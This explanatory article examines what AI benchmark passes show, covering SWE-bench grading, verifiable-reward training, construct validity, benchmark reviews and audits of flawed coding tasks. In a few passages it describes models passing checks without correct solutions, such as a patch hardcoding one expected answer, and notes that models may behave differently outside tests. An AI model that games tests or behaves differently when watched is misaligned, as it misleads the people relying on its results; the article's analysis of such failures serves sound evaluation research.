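# What passing a test shows about an AI system: capability, safety and the critique of verification-first software development

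## What does it mean for an AI system to pass a test?

AI developers measure their systems mostly with automatic tests. A company that releases a new language model, the kind of AI that produces text and computer code, usually publishes its scores on several benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. The tasks range from school mathematics to repairs of real software. The grader decides whether an attempt counts as a success. It may be a person or another model, but for code it is usually a test suite, a collection of automatic checks that run a program and report pass or fail for each expected behaviour.

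Developers publish test passes as a sign of an AI system's skill, use them in training, and increasingly treat them as sufficient reason to use AI-written code. How well a pass supports these uses depends on what the test checked and what people conclude from the result. Software repair is a good example for studying both because every step from task to verdict can be inspected.

### One bug report, from start to finish

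SWE-bench is a benchmark of repair tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task starts from an issue, which is a public report on the code-sharing site GitHub of a bug or missing feature. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains how the grading works and presents a subset of 500 tasks that professional developers screened for fairness.

One of the tasks the screeners approved concerns SymPy, a library for algebra. A user had reported that the function `kernS`, which turns text into a mathematical expression, crashed on "(2*x)/(x-1)" because the program used a variable before giving it a value. This report and a copy of the SymPy code go to a coding agent, an AI model that reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps. The agent looks for the fault and edits the files. The resulting set of changes is its patch.

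The grader then tests the patch. When SymPy's programmers fixed the bug, they added a test along with the fix, and the benchmark hides that test from the agent. Hidden tests come in two groups. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. Here, the new test requires `kernS` to return 2*x/(x-1) for the text that triggered the bug. Pass-to-pass tests already pass on the old code and should still pass after the patch, so they catch a patch that fixes one thing and breaks another. The patch must pass every test in both groups. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) write this rule as a product in *CodeLift*. If each test result *o* is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the verdict on a patch is *o*₁ × *o*₂ × … × *o*ₘ, so a single failed test makes the verdict 0.

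The screeners had to judge whether each test would accept every valid repair, and they gave the `kernS` test their best mark because it would. But the test would also accept a patch that recognised this one expression and returned the expected answer, while the function still crashed on similar expressions. That would be a false pass, which is a wrong solution that the grader accepts.

Graders also produce false fails. In another SWE-bench task, a user of the machine-learning library scikit-learn reported that a function accepted a setting called `copy` and then ignored it. The hidden test required the repaired code to warn that the setting was being phased out, in the exact words the project's programmers had agreed on in a discussion the agent could not read. An agent that made the setting work instead would fail. OpenAI judged the task nearly impossible and used it to explain why the benchmark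 needed screening.

### What people use the check for

Most visibly, developers use the tests to score agents, running an agent on every task and reporting the share it resolves. In August 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o resolved 33.2% of the 500 screened tasks. By February 2026, the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba had reported 75.3% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking in the paper *SWE-Universe*.

The same check can also serve as a reward in training. In reinforcement learning a model makes many attempts at a task, and the training procedure adjusts it so that the better-rewarded attempts become more likely. For chatbots, the reward had usually come from a second model that had learned to predict which answers people prefer. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for a method that puts a checking function in that model's place. Training then maximises the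 average of

*v*(*x*, *y*) − β · KL

where *v* is the reward that the checking function gives to answer *y* on task *x*. KL measures how far the model has drifted from its starting point, and β sets how much the drift costs. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) credits the method with removing both the subjectivity of human preference judgments and the expense of collecting them. It works wherever a program can check the answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists mathematics, code, formal logic, factual questions and games, and names one remaining way for the reward to go wrong: the model may find solutions that pass the check without being correct.

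Developers use this method on a large scale. The Qwen team built 807,693 test-graded software environments from code changes on GitHub and trained models in them. Xu and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model with the all-or-nothing reward, which raised its first-attempt success rate on the screened SWE-bench tasks from 26.0% to 34.6%.

Much depends, however, on how test results are turned into a reward. Rewarding the fraction of tests passed gives credit for partial progress, which all-or-nothing grading does not, but it can also favour an agent that does nothing over one that fixes the bug. On a task with 2 fail-to-pass tests and 98 pass-to-pass tests, an agent that changes nothing scores 98%, while one that fixes the bug but breaks three old behaviours scores 97%. When Xu and colleagues trained on the raw fraction, training soon collapsed. They did better, reaching 38.3%,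 with a method that gives more weight to tests that few attempts pass and credits useful intermediate steps.

The third use, accepting finished software, is much older than AI coding. *Seven Basic Principles of Software Engineering* (Boehm, 1983) describes the practice at TRW, the American contractor where Boehm worked. An independent test team accepted a module only after tests had exercised every branch and executable statement, the module had passed a list of functional checks that the team had prepared from the design, and an automatic checker had confirmed that it followed the project's programming standards. The module then went on to more testing by other people. In verification-first development, where AI generates the code and a team accepts whatever passes tests or proofs fixed in advance, those tests or proofs may be the last check before the software is used.

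### What people conclude from a pass

Passing the `kernS` task shows that the patched program gave the right result on one expression and still passes the older tests, and any larger conclusion is an inference.

One such conclusion is that the system can fix bugs in unfamiliar software. A passing score supports this only if the tasks resemble that work and the model did not simply remember the answers. OpenAI warned that models had probably seen the SWE-bench tasks in training, since the projects are public. The score also depends on the scaffold, the surrounding software that lets a model search and edit files. On a smaller version of the benchmark, GPT-4 resolved between 2.7% and 28.3% of the tasks depending on its scaffold. Specialists call these problems of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure.

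People also use test results to conclude that a system is safe. OpenAI used SWE-bench as one of several ways to track whether its models could act autonomously enough to raise their risk rating. A low score is reassuring in this case, so false fails are dangerous because they make a model look weaker than it is. GPT-4o scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on the screened tasks. An easier mix of tasks may explain part of the increase, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests that unfair tests had led the benchmark to understate the model's ability. Other safety tests measure good conduct, such as refusing dangerous requests, and passing them is reassuring only if the model behaves the same way outside tests.

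The remaining conclusion is that the software serves its purpose. This seems easy to conclude for the `kernS` patch, since a user complained of a crash and the crash is gone. For most software, the behaviour that tests can check is less closely related to the reason somebody wanted the program.

### Verification and validation

Software engineers have long distinguished verification from validation. Verification means checking that a program meets its specification, a precise statement of how it must behave, while validation means checking that it meets the need it was built for. In 1984 Barry Boehm summarized verification as the question "am I building the product right?" and validation as "am I building the right product?" The textbook *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* repeats both questions.

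In an example from Boehm's 1983 paper, a client asks for a system that gives a "real-time response" to status queries. No test can settle whether a program does that, so the engineers rewrite the requirement as a limit of 2 seconds for one type of query, 10 seconds for another and 2 minutes for a third, which they can check with a stopwatch. Boehm recommended this kind of rewriting because it exposes ambiguities that otherwise surface late and at great expense. But timing the responses cannot show whether 10 seconds is soon enough for the operator. If that limit was poorly chosen, the system can pass its test and still be too slow.

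This kind of error is common. Boehm used records from TRW and IBM to argue that errors in requirements and design outnumber coding errors on large projects. Those records are half a century old and describe human programmers, so the proportions may well differ for code that AI writes. But such errors escape testing in the same way. If the specification contains a mistake and the tests are based on the specification, a program that follows the specification will reproduce the mistake and pass.

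In *Introduction to Software Verification and Validation*, a teaching module for the Software Engineering Institute, Collofello (1988) follows the computer scientist William Howden in writing that a program's correctness cannot be proved absolutely. A proof shows that one description of a product is equivalent to another, so it supports a claim of correctness only if the specification exactly reflects what the user expects. Collofello also cautions that the terminology in this area is confusing. He uses "validation" for checking finished software against its requirements, which would be verification under Boehm's questions.

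### The case for verification-first development

If tests can miss the need behind a program, why build so much on them? The best answer begins with an observation about effort. Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, points out that many tasks are far easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes a long time to solve and moments to check. A team of engineers needs years to write the code behind a site like Instagram, while any layperson can quickly see whether the site works. (The layperson sees whether photos load, of course, and has no easy way to see whether strangers can read private messages.)

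From this Wei, an AI researcher, derives what he calls verifier's law: the easier it is to verify a task, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He lists five conditions that make a task trainable:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
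4. The result of the check tracks the quality of the solution as tightly as possible.
5. It is easy to rank many solutions to one problem from better to worse.

Tests can grade code quickly and at scale. They are less good at ranking solutions, since a patch either passes or fails, though Wei notes that averaging over many tasks yields a graded signal. The fourth condition is the hardest to meet, because every false pass or false fail makes the test result a less reliable measure of the code's quality.

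Wei adds that people can make a task easier to check by doing some work beforehand. Reading a program to see whether it is correct is tedious, but once somebody has written tests with ample coverage, checking any number of candidate programs is quick. Verification-first development saves effort mainly because people concentrate on the tests once instead of examining every version of the code. In the most favourable cases, the check measures exactly what people want to improve. Wei's example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that works by guess and check, on problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of unit size. The only goal there is to make the outer hexagon smaller, and the score measures its size.

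As evidence for the law, Wei observes that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has so far solved them. He also says that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. Popular benchmarks therefore overrepresent verifiable tasks, so the record is good evidence that AI solves such tasks but weak evidence about how soon it will solve others.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, reached a similar view from the history of computing in *Verifiability* (November 2025). He argues that in the 1980s the best predictor of whether a computer would take over a task, such as typing or bookkeeping, was whether somebody could specify it as a fixed procedure. With AI, the best predictor is whether a machine can verify the result, because a model can then practise the task. The practice environment must allow fresh starts, permit a great many attempts,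 and reward each attempt automatically. Karpathy uses this to explain why progress is "jagged", with mathematics and code advancing quickly while creative and strategic work, which has to rely on imitation or on skills carried over from elsewhere, lags behind. He also lists time spent watching videos as verifiable. A platform can measure that time exactly, and AI can learn to increase it whether or not the viewers are better off.

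The practical argument for relying on tests may be the hardest to answer, because people can no longer read all the code. According to Analytics Drift's *Karpathy Declares Vibe Coding Obsolete, Introduces Agentic Engineering at Sequoia AI Ascent*, Karpathy wrote about 80% of his own code in November 2025 and was delegating about 80% to agents a month later. He also described an OpenAI coding model that works for an hour and restructures an entire code base, in a remark quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog. Checking someone else's program by reading it can take as long as writing it, as Wei notes of some data-processing code. A team that reads everything therefore loses much of the speed it gained from agents, whereas it can rerun a test suite after every change.

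People also miss errors when they read code. Boehm cites an estimate that inspections would have caught 63% of the errors analyzed from projects that had not inspected their code.

On its most persuasive reading, verification-first development also leaves room for validation. Machines check the code so that people can attend to what it is for. In a 2026 interview quoted in Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Karpathy said he was becoming the bottleneck in knowing what to build and why it was worth doing. On this view, human attention is scarce and should go to those questions. The argument assumes that people will use the time they save in that way.

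### A wrong program with a perfect score

Suppose the organiser of a small race wants the finishing times listed fastest first. A coding agent writes a one-line Python function, `sorted(set(times))`, and the organiser tries it on three examples.

| Times in minutes | Expected result | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
| 61, 58, 64 | 58, 61, 64 | 58, 61, 64 |
| 70 | 70 | 70 |
| 90, 75, 82, 60 | 60, 75, 82, 90 | 60, 75, 82, 90 |

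The function passes all three tests but is wrong. It uses Python's `set`, which discards repeated values. If two runners tie at 58 minutes and a third finishes in 61, the function returns only 58 and 61, leaving out one runner's time. None of the tests included a tie. If these tests had determined the reward in training, the faulty function would have scored as high as a correct one.

A fourth example with a tie would expose the fault, but somebody has to think of it. Testing every possible input is impractical, as Collofello says of most programs. Ten runners with whole-number times from 1 to 100 minutes can produce 100¹⁰ different lists, which would take about three million years to test at a million per second. Each test also needs an oracle, an independent source of the right answer.

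A more complete specification requires that no time in the result be larger than the one after it, and that every time appear as often in the result as in the original list. The faulty function always meets the first requirement but violates the second whenever two runners tie. A programmer could check both requirements on thousands of random lists, or prove mathematically that they hold for every possible list.

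The agent removes `set`, and the function now meets the full specification. The organiser prints the list, pins it up at the finish line, and finds that it has ten finishing times but no names. The organiser would have discovered this by showing a draft to one of the runners, but not by running more tests of the sorting.

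## When is a test score good evidence of an ability?

Long before AI developers, psychologists had to infer abilities such as reasoning from test answers because they could not measure them directly, as they could height. They call such a quality a construct. In 1955 Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed a way to check whether the inference is sound. Freiesleben (2026) explains in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* that they defined a construct by its place in a "nomological network", a theory of how it relates to other constructs and to observable behaviour. A theory of reasoning might predict that good reasoners also continue number sequences well and have a strong working memory. If scores on a new reasoning test follow the predicted pattern, psychologists gain confidence in both the test and the theory, but if they do not, either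 could be wrong.

Samuel Messick and Michael Kane later argued that validity is a property of the conclusions people draw from a test score, not of the test itself. On their view, anyone who uses a score has to give evidence for their particular interpretation of it.

A hiring test at the AI company Anthropic shows why the difference matters. Since early 2024, the company has asked applicants for its performance engineering team to speed up code for a simulated computer chip. More than 1,000 people have completed the test, and it has helped Anthropic hire dozens of engineers. Then Claude Opus 4, one of the company's own models, outperformed most human applicants within the same time limit, according to Anthropic's *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* (2026). The tasks and scoring were the same, but the scores had become weaker evidence of an applicant's skill because the applicant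 might have handed the work to Claude. Claude's score also did not show that it could do an engineer's job, because Anthropic had learned how the test related to job performance in people, and a model may do well for different reasons.

Freiesleben, a philosopher of science, thinks AI researchers should nevertheless start with Cronbach and Meehl. Messick and Kane's approach works best when everyone already knows what the test is meant to measure, and nobody has settled what "reasoning" means for a language model. He recommends drawing up the network before writing any test items and basing the first draft on human psychology, though he accepts that abilities may relate to one another differently in models. AI researchers can run as many different tests as they like on the same model, whereas psychologists can rarely give the same people dozens. This much theory is probably unnecessary for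 a modest claim, such as that an agent can repair bugs in Python libraries, but it becomes important when a developer says that a model can reason.

### Kinds of evidence

Content validity is the degree to which a test's tasks cover all the important parts of an ability. A programming benchmark that contains only bug repairs doesn't test the design of new software, so a high score is weak evidence of design skill. A less obvious gap occurs in the American mathematics exam AIME. Students take it without calculators, so its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, point out that a model's results on such questions would not predict how well it handles larger numbers.

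Convergent validity is the degree to which scores agree with other tests of the same ability. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) gives the example of two mathematics benchmarks, MATH and FrontierMath. If both measure mathematical skill, a model that is above average on one should be above average on the other. Discriminant validity requires that scores agree less closely with tests of different abilities. If MATH scores agreed with history trivia scores as closely as with FrontierMath scores, researchers would have evidence of a general ability to do well on benchmarks, but no particular reason to call that ability mathematical.

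Agreement between tests can also mislead. Two coding benchmarks built from the same public projects might rank models similarly because some models had memorised both. Checking criterion validity guards against this by comparing scores with an outcome that matters outside the test. For a software repair benchmark, that outcome might be whether a project's maintainers would accept the agent's patches.

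### Why more tasks do not make a test valid

Benchmark scores also vary by chance, and this is a separate problem from validity. Suppose an agent solves 80% of 500 tasks. If the tasks are a random sample from some larger collection, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20 / 500) ≈ 0.035,

or about 3.5 percentage points. The agent's success rate on the whole collection is therefore plausibly anywhere from 76.5% to 83.5%. If a second agent scores 83% on its own random sample of 500, the margin on the difference between the two is about 4.8 points, so the lead could easily be luck. Giving both agents the same tasks usually narrows that margin, because neither can benefit from having drawn an easier set.

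The formula assumes that the tasks are independent. But the tasks in SWE-bench come from only 12 projects, and an agent that understands one project well may solve many of its tasks. So the true margin of error for a claim about Python software in general is probably wider than the formula gives.

Adding tasks shrinks the margin of error, to about 0.35 points with 50,000 tasks. But suppose every task is a short repair, while the work a company wants done is half short repairs and half long ones. If the agent solves 80% of the short repairs and 30% of the long ones, it will succeed on 55% of the company's work. The larger benchmark would still give it a score of about 80%, about 25 points too high. The margin of error doesn't account for this gap, and only a different choice of tasks can correct it.

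### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues examined how carefully benchmark designers deal with these problems. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published from 2018 to 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model narrowed them to 522. A team of 29 experts then selected 445 papers that introduced a benchmark for language models and answered the same questions about each.

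Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they set out to measure. The reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions contested, either because the concept has many possible definitions or because it has no clear one. "Harmlessness", a common target of alignment benchmarks, is one such concept. Only about 41% of all the benchmarks had a widely accepted definition of what they measured. In 61.2% of cases, the benchmark measured a combination of abilities, which makes a single score hard to interpret unless the designers also report a score for each ability.

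Designers often chose tasks for convenience. In 12.3% of cases they relied entirely on data that was easy to obtain, and in another 27.0% they did so in part. Only 17.1% drew any of their tasks at random from a defined range, and fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and 53.4% offered some evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to.

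Using a convenience sample is a more serious failing than leaving out the margin of error. A reader who knows the score and the number of tasks can work out a rough margin years later. But nobody can work out how much error a convenience sample introduced, because there is no record of the tasks that the designers never considered.

The percentages are approximate. Most papers had one main reviewer, and when a second reviewer assessed a random sample of 46 papers, agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies publish outside conferences, including some of the ones developers now cite most.

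Bean and colleagues turn their findings into eight recommendations and apply them to GSM8K, a widely used benchmark of school mathematics problems.

| Recommendation | How GSM8K compares |
|---|---|
| Define what the benchmark measures | It names informal reasoning, tested through school mathematics, but does not score reading comprehension and logic separately |
| Measure that and nothing else | The problems also need arithmetic; the creators gave their own model a calculator but did not make one part of the benchmark |
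| Choose representative tasks | Writers worked from varied prompts and people checked the results, but there are no reworded versions of the questions |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | The questions were new |
| Prepare for contamination | It has no reserve of secret questions, and models do markedly worse on a newer set of similar problems |
| Use statistics to compare models | The sample is large, and the creators report variation over repeated runs |
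| Analyse the errors | The creators did not do this |
| Justify the benchmark's validity | The creators explain how it improves on older mathematics sets, but not how such problems relate to logical reasoning in general |

Their verdict depends on how the score is interpreted, as Messick and Kane would expect. They consider GSM8K a generally valid measure of performance on school mathematics questions but find less support for interpreting it as a measure of logical reasoning. They also suspect that contamination, the presence of test questions in training data, has helped raise scores over the years.

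### Separating ability from model size

Careful design improves a single benchmark. Ryan Kearns, who also worked on the review, asked in his Oxford thesis whether statistics could extract an ability from many imperfect benchmarks at once. Psychologists do this with latent factor models. For a single ability the model is

score = loading × ability + error

The loading measures how strongly a benchmark's scores depend on the ability. The error covers everything specific to that benchmark, such as a confusing answer format. Suppose scores and ability are in standard units, and two benchmarks have loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 on the same ability and nothing else in common. Their scores should then correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. A researcher can work backwards from the correlations among many benchmarks to estimate the loadings and then the abilities. With several abilities the equation becomes *x*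 = *Lf* + *e*, where *x* lists a model's benchmark scores, *f* lists its abilities, *L* is a table of loadings and *e* lists the errors. Convergent validity would mean that all the mathematics benchmarks have high loadings on one ability, and discriminant validity would mean that history trivia has low loadings on that ability.

Language models' scores on different tests may be correlated because larger models, which have more adjustable parameters, tend to do better at nearly everything. Kearns describes an analysis of 591 models by Ilić and Gignac in which scores on different tests correlated at 0.73 on average. One dominant factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation, and Ilić and Gignac named it "Artificial General Ability", after the general factor in human intelligence research. Kearns suspects that such factors are mostly a stand-in for size. The evidence he cites is mixed. Size explained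 only a quarter of the variation in Ilić and Gignac's factor, but in a smaller study of 29 models, the leading factor had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of model size.

Computer scientists use formulas called scaling laws to predict how a model's performance improves as its developers increase its size, training data and computing power. One version predicts benchmark scores with an S-shaped curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off near the maximum. Another version, by Ruan and colleagues, first condenses the scores of 77 models into three numbers for each model and treats those as its capabilities. This condensing step has no error term, so if a benchmark has an awkward answer format, the effect of that format ends up in the estimate of what the model can do.

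Kearns combined the two approaches in what he calls the structured capabilities model. Size helps to determine ability, and ability then determines scores, with room for error:

ability = *w* × log(size) + remainder

score = loading × ability + error

Here *w* is how much an ability grows with model size. The remainder makes one model better or worse than others of its size. Kearns also transformed the scores to fit an S-shaped curve that starts at the level of guessing, since guessing alone gets half of all two-option questions right.

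Kearns tested this on 4,395 openly available models and 19 groups of multiple-choice tasks, among them recognising sarcasm and working out logical formulas. He compared ordinary factor models with versions that included size, using measures of fit that penalise needless complexity. The structured model fitted better, and the dominant factor that had seemed to track size disappeared. He also compared his model with Ruan and colleagues' method, estimating each AI model's abilities from some of the task groups and using them to predict its scores on a group he had held back. His model predicted these scores more accurately.

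The result is useful mainly as a warning that benchmarks may agree with one another because bigger models do better on all of them, and a researcher who ignores size can mistake this agreement for an ability. The method needs more work before it can measure today's systems well. All the tasks were multiple-choice, and the leaderboard that supplied the scores closed in March 2025 because its tests did not assess newer skills such as acting as an agent. Developers also often keep the size of their leading models secret. Kearns says that the statistical model cannot establish that size causes ability.

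### The argument against "general" benchmarks

Some critics doubt that better statistics could justify the broadest claims. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) compares benchmarks that researchers present as measures of general ability to the museum in a children's book, *Grover and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Museum*. The museum is said to contain everything, but after visiting rooms such as the Tall Hall and the Carrot Room, Grover reaches a door labelled "Everything Else" that leads outdoors.

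Raji and colleagues' main examples are ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of language tasks. Both grew out of the common task framework, a practice that the American defence research agency DARPA adopted in the late 1980s. Competing teams train their systems on the same data, and the organisers score them on separate test data. This works well when everyone wants the same narrow thing, such as an accurate transcript of speech. Raji and colleagues argue that researchers then applied the framework too broadly, by treating a few such contests as milestones towards "visual understanding" or "language understanding". Any dataset is finite and made at a particular time for a particular purpose, so in their view it cannot represent abilities this vague.

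A finite test can still represent a much larger set of tasks. An opinion poll of 1,000 people can represent a country of millions because the pollsters know whom they are trying to represent and can draw a fair sample. The more persuasive part of the argument is that "language understanding" has no such population. Nobody has a list of all the tasks that would count, or an agreed way to weight them, so nobody can say whether GLUE is a fair sample. Bean and colleagues' figures on contested definitions and convenience samples suggest that later benchmarks have the same problem as the ones Raji and colleagues had in mind.

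Raji and colleagues object to the word "general" but do not dispute that benchmarks are useful. An earlier version of their paper, *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World*, called for more attention to focused and explicitly defined problems. Since then, commercial pressure has been in the other direction. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) reports that companies' press releases and blog posts, with benchmark results the companies selected themselves, now largely define the state of the art for researchers and the public.

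### Why rankings can survive

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt defends benchmarks while accepting most of the criticism of them. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, where he is a director, he lists the familiar complaints that benchmarks narrow research, invite gaming and give a distorted picture of what models can do, and writes, "All of this is true." He calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" because they advanced the field while breaking the rules of statistics. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he believes benchmarks are fundamentally broken but fixable.

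Progress alone is a poor defence of benchmarks. ImageNet was central to the advances in image recognition of the 2010s, but no one can rerun that decade without it, and Hardt (2026), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls the success of benchmarks an observation made in hindsight. He has better evidence for a narrower claim, which is that benchmarks contribute to science mainly by ranking models, not by measuring any one of them.

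The best-known test of this took place in 2019, when researchers built new test sets for ImageNet by following the original procedure. As Koyejo recounts in *Compass and certificate*, the accuracy of existing models fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but their ranking hardly changed. For *ImageNot* (2024), Hardt's research group built a dataset of noisy web images that was as large as ImageNet but otherwise as different from it as they could make it. They then trained the main model designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch. The designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, and each improved on its predecessors by about the same relative amount.

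Suppose two image classifiers score 90% and 85% on one test, then 78% and 73% on a new test with blurrier photographs. Accuracy depends on the photographs, so neither 90% nor 78% is the better model's true accuracy, but it leads by 5 points on both tests because both scores fall by 12. Comparing models cancels out an error that affects them all equally, but an error that affects one model more than another remains and may reverse their order.

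### Using the same test set again and again

Statisticians had a reason to expect rankings to fail. A test set gives an unbiased estimate of accuracy when researchers use it once, on a finished model. In practice, researchers test a model, change it in response to the score and test it again, thousands of times. This can fit the model to the chance features of one test set.

Repeated submissions can raise a test score without any skill. In a contest with 10,000 yes-or-no questions and a public scoreboard, a contestant could submit random answers many times, keep the entries that happen to score above 50%, and combine them by majority vote. The combined entry would score clearly above 50% on this test but only about 50% on fresh questions, because each score reveals a little about the test's answers. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting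 from test set reuse*, show that after *k* submissions to a test with *n* yes-or-no questions, the possible inflation grows in proportion to √(*k*/*n*). Four times as many submissions can therefore double it. With 100 submissions and 10,000 questions, √(*k*/*n*) is 0.1, so the inflation could reach several percentage points. They also proved that the possible inflation is smaller when each question has many possible answers.

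Actual contests have suffered much less than this. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* examined more than 100 competitions on the website Kaggle, where contestants repeatedly checked their progress on a public ranking, but a separate test set, used only once, decided the winner. It compared the two rankings and found little sign of substantial overfitting. Miller (2022), in *Validity Challenges in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, found none on SQuAD, a reading comprehension benchmark, and suggested that similarity between models may be the reason. If a hundred models make nearly the same mistakes, their scores reveal little more about the test set than one model's score would.

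These findings are reassuring about honest competition on a fixed test, but they do not cover contamination, in which a model's training data contains the test's questions and answers. The training data may include the entire test, whereas a scoreboard leaks information about it only gradually.

### What changes with language models

Hardt thinks that language models have weakened the case for trusting rankings as well. Competitors on ImageNet all trained on the same pictures, but developers of language models train on huge collections of text from the web, and outsiders usually cannot tell how much of it resembled the test. A weaker model may rank higher because it trained on more text like the test. Hardt proposes giving every model the same additional training on the task before testing it. This works only if the evaluator can train the models.

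Combining many tasks in one ranking creates another problem. Suppose model A beats model B on two tasks, B beats A on a third, and the benchmark ranks models by their average place. A leads with an average of 1.33 to B's 1.67. Two weaker models then join, finishing below both A and B on the first two tasks but between B and A on the third. A's average place is now 2, while B's is still 1.67, so B leads although neither model has changed. Averaging raw scores would prevent this reversal, but tasks with widely spread scores would then count for more than others. Hardt traces the difficulty to voting theory, in which no method of combining rankings is perfect. The combined ranking becomes more sensitive to changes that should not matter as the tasks become more varied.

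A test also can't rank the leading models reliably when they all score near the maximum, because the remaining differences may reflect chance or mistakes in the answer key. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and many other reasoning benchmarks as clearly saturated. Koyejo cites a 2026 finding that close to half of widely used benchmarks no longer separate the leading models. Coding benchmarks can be short-lived for other reasons too. Ganhotra's *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026) recounts that OpenAI withdrew its screened version of SWE-bench in February 2026, 18 months after its release.

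Harder tests need graders who can recognise a good answer, and Hardt warns that people are becoming unable to do this. Models can grade one another, but they favour their own answers. Statisticians can correct for that bias with a small number of human judgments. But when the model under test is at least as good as the model judging it, evaluators still need at least half as many human judgments as they would without the model judge, even with the best possible correction.

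### Choosing a model and trusting one

Hardt and his critics disagree less than it may appear, because they are discussing different uses of a score. Sanmi Koyejo, a computer scientist at Stanford, compares a good ranking to a compass and a trustworthy absolute score to a certificate. The ImageNet experiments support using benchmarks to rank designs, because a researcher who chose the better of two designs on ImageNet would probably have chosen well for other image datasets. They don't support trusting the absolute scores, since accuracy fell by more than ten points in the same experiments when models were tested on new photographs from the same sources. *ImageNot* itself cautions against applying its result to scores used as measures of what a model can do.

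Raji and colleagues give good reasons to reject the claim that a high score on GLUE demonstrates an understanding of language. Even if they are right, the top model on GLUE may still have been better than the one in tenth place. The models in the ImageNet experiments had all trained on the same data, so those results don't show that today's rankings of language models are as dependable as the ImageNet rankings.

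The two uses also differ in whom a mistake harms. A research team that follows a misleading benchmark wastes some of its own time and computing power, but a company that releases a product before it is ready largely harms people who had no say in the test. Companies can run a small trial first. A regulator that must decide before release has fewer ways to try a system out, and developers will aim their training at whatever threshold it writes into the rules. The regulator also needs an absolute standard, since a model can be safer than all its rivals and still be dangerous. Koyejo notes that certificates based on such a standard exist for aircraft and medical devices, but writes that we mostly do not yet know how to build one for AI systems that people can put to almost any use.

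## What did audits of the leading coding benchmarks find?

From late 2024, companies that released a new model usually reported its score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repair tasks that OpenAI's screeners had approved. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were responsible for the remaining failures. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) traced many of them to the tasks and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. Five months later, OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro as well and withdrew the recommendation.

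### Why a project's own tests make poor graders

The hidden tests for a SWE-bench task come from a pull request, a proposed code change that a project's members discuss before accepting. The same pull request contains a fix, called the reference patch, which shows that the task has a solution.

Programmers write tests for a pull request to confirm that one particular change works. The tests can refer to details of that change, since nobody expects to run them on a different fix for the same bug. But a benchmark uses them to judge fixes written by agents that saw neither the change nor the discussion around it.

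One task comes from Pylint, a program that checks Python code. A user asked for its diagrams to show the types that programmers had declared. The project's fix included a new helper function, `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name. That name isn't in the issue, so an agent that adds the feature some other way fails before any test runs. OpenAI calls tests like these narrow, and it calls tests wide if they check behaviour that the description leaves out. For example, a SymPy pull request fixed three separate issues in the `nthroot_mod` function, but the benchmark's description covers only one of them. Models often fixed that one correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

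### 82 flawed tasks

OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem the engineers reported. OpenAI concluded that 82 of the tasks (59.4%) had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or person. Of these, 49 had tests that were too narrow, 26 had tests that were too wide, and 7 had other problems.

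The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 did not solve consistently. The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of the whole benchmark. The 362 tasks that OpenAI did not audit may also have flaws, but o3 solved those consistently, so their tests are more likely to be too lenient than too strict.

If all 82 flawed tasks were impossible, a model that solved everything else would score 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The best reported score was 80.9%, which suggested that models could legitimately gain little more on the benchmark.

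### Scores above the ceiling

Models passed 83.6% within two months. In April 2026 Anthropic reported 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview, averaged over five trials. A table in R&D World (2026), drawn from the companies' own reports, lists 95.5% for Anthropic's Mythos 5, 95.0% for its Fable 5 and 88.6% for its Opus 4.8.

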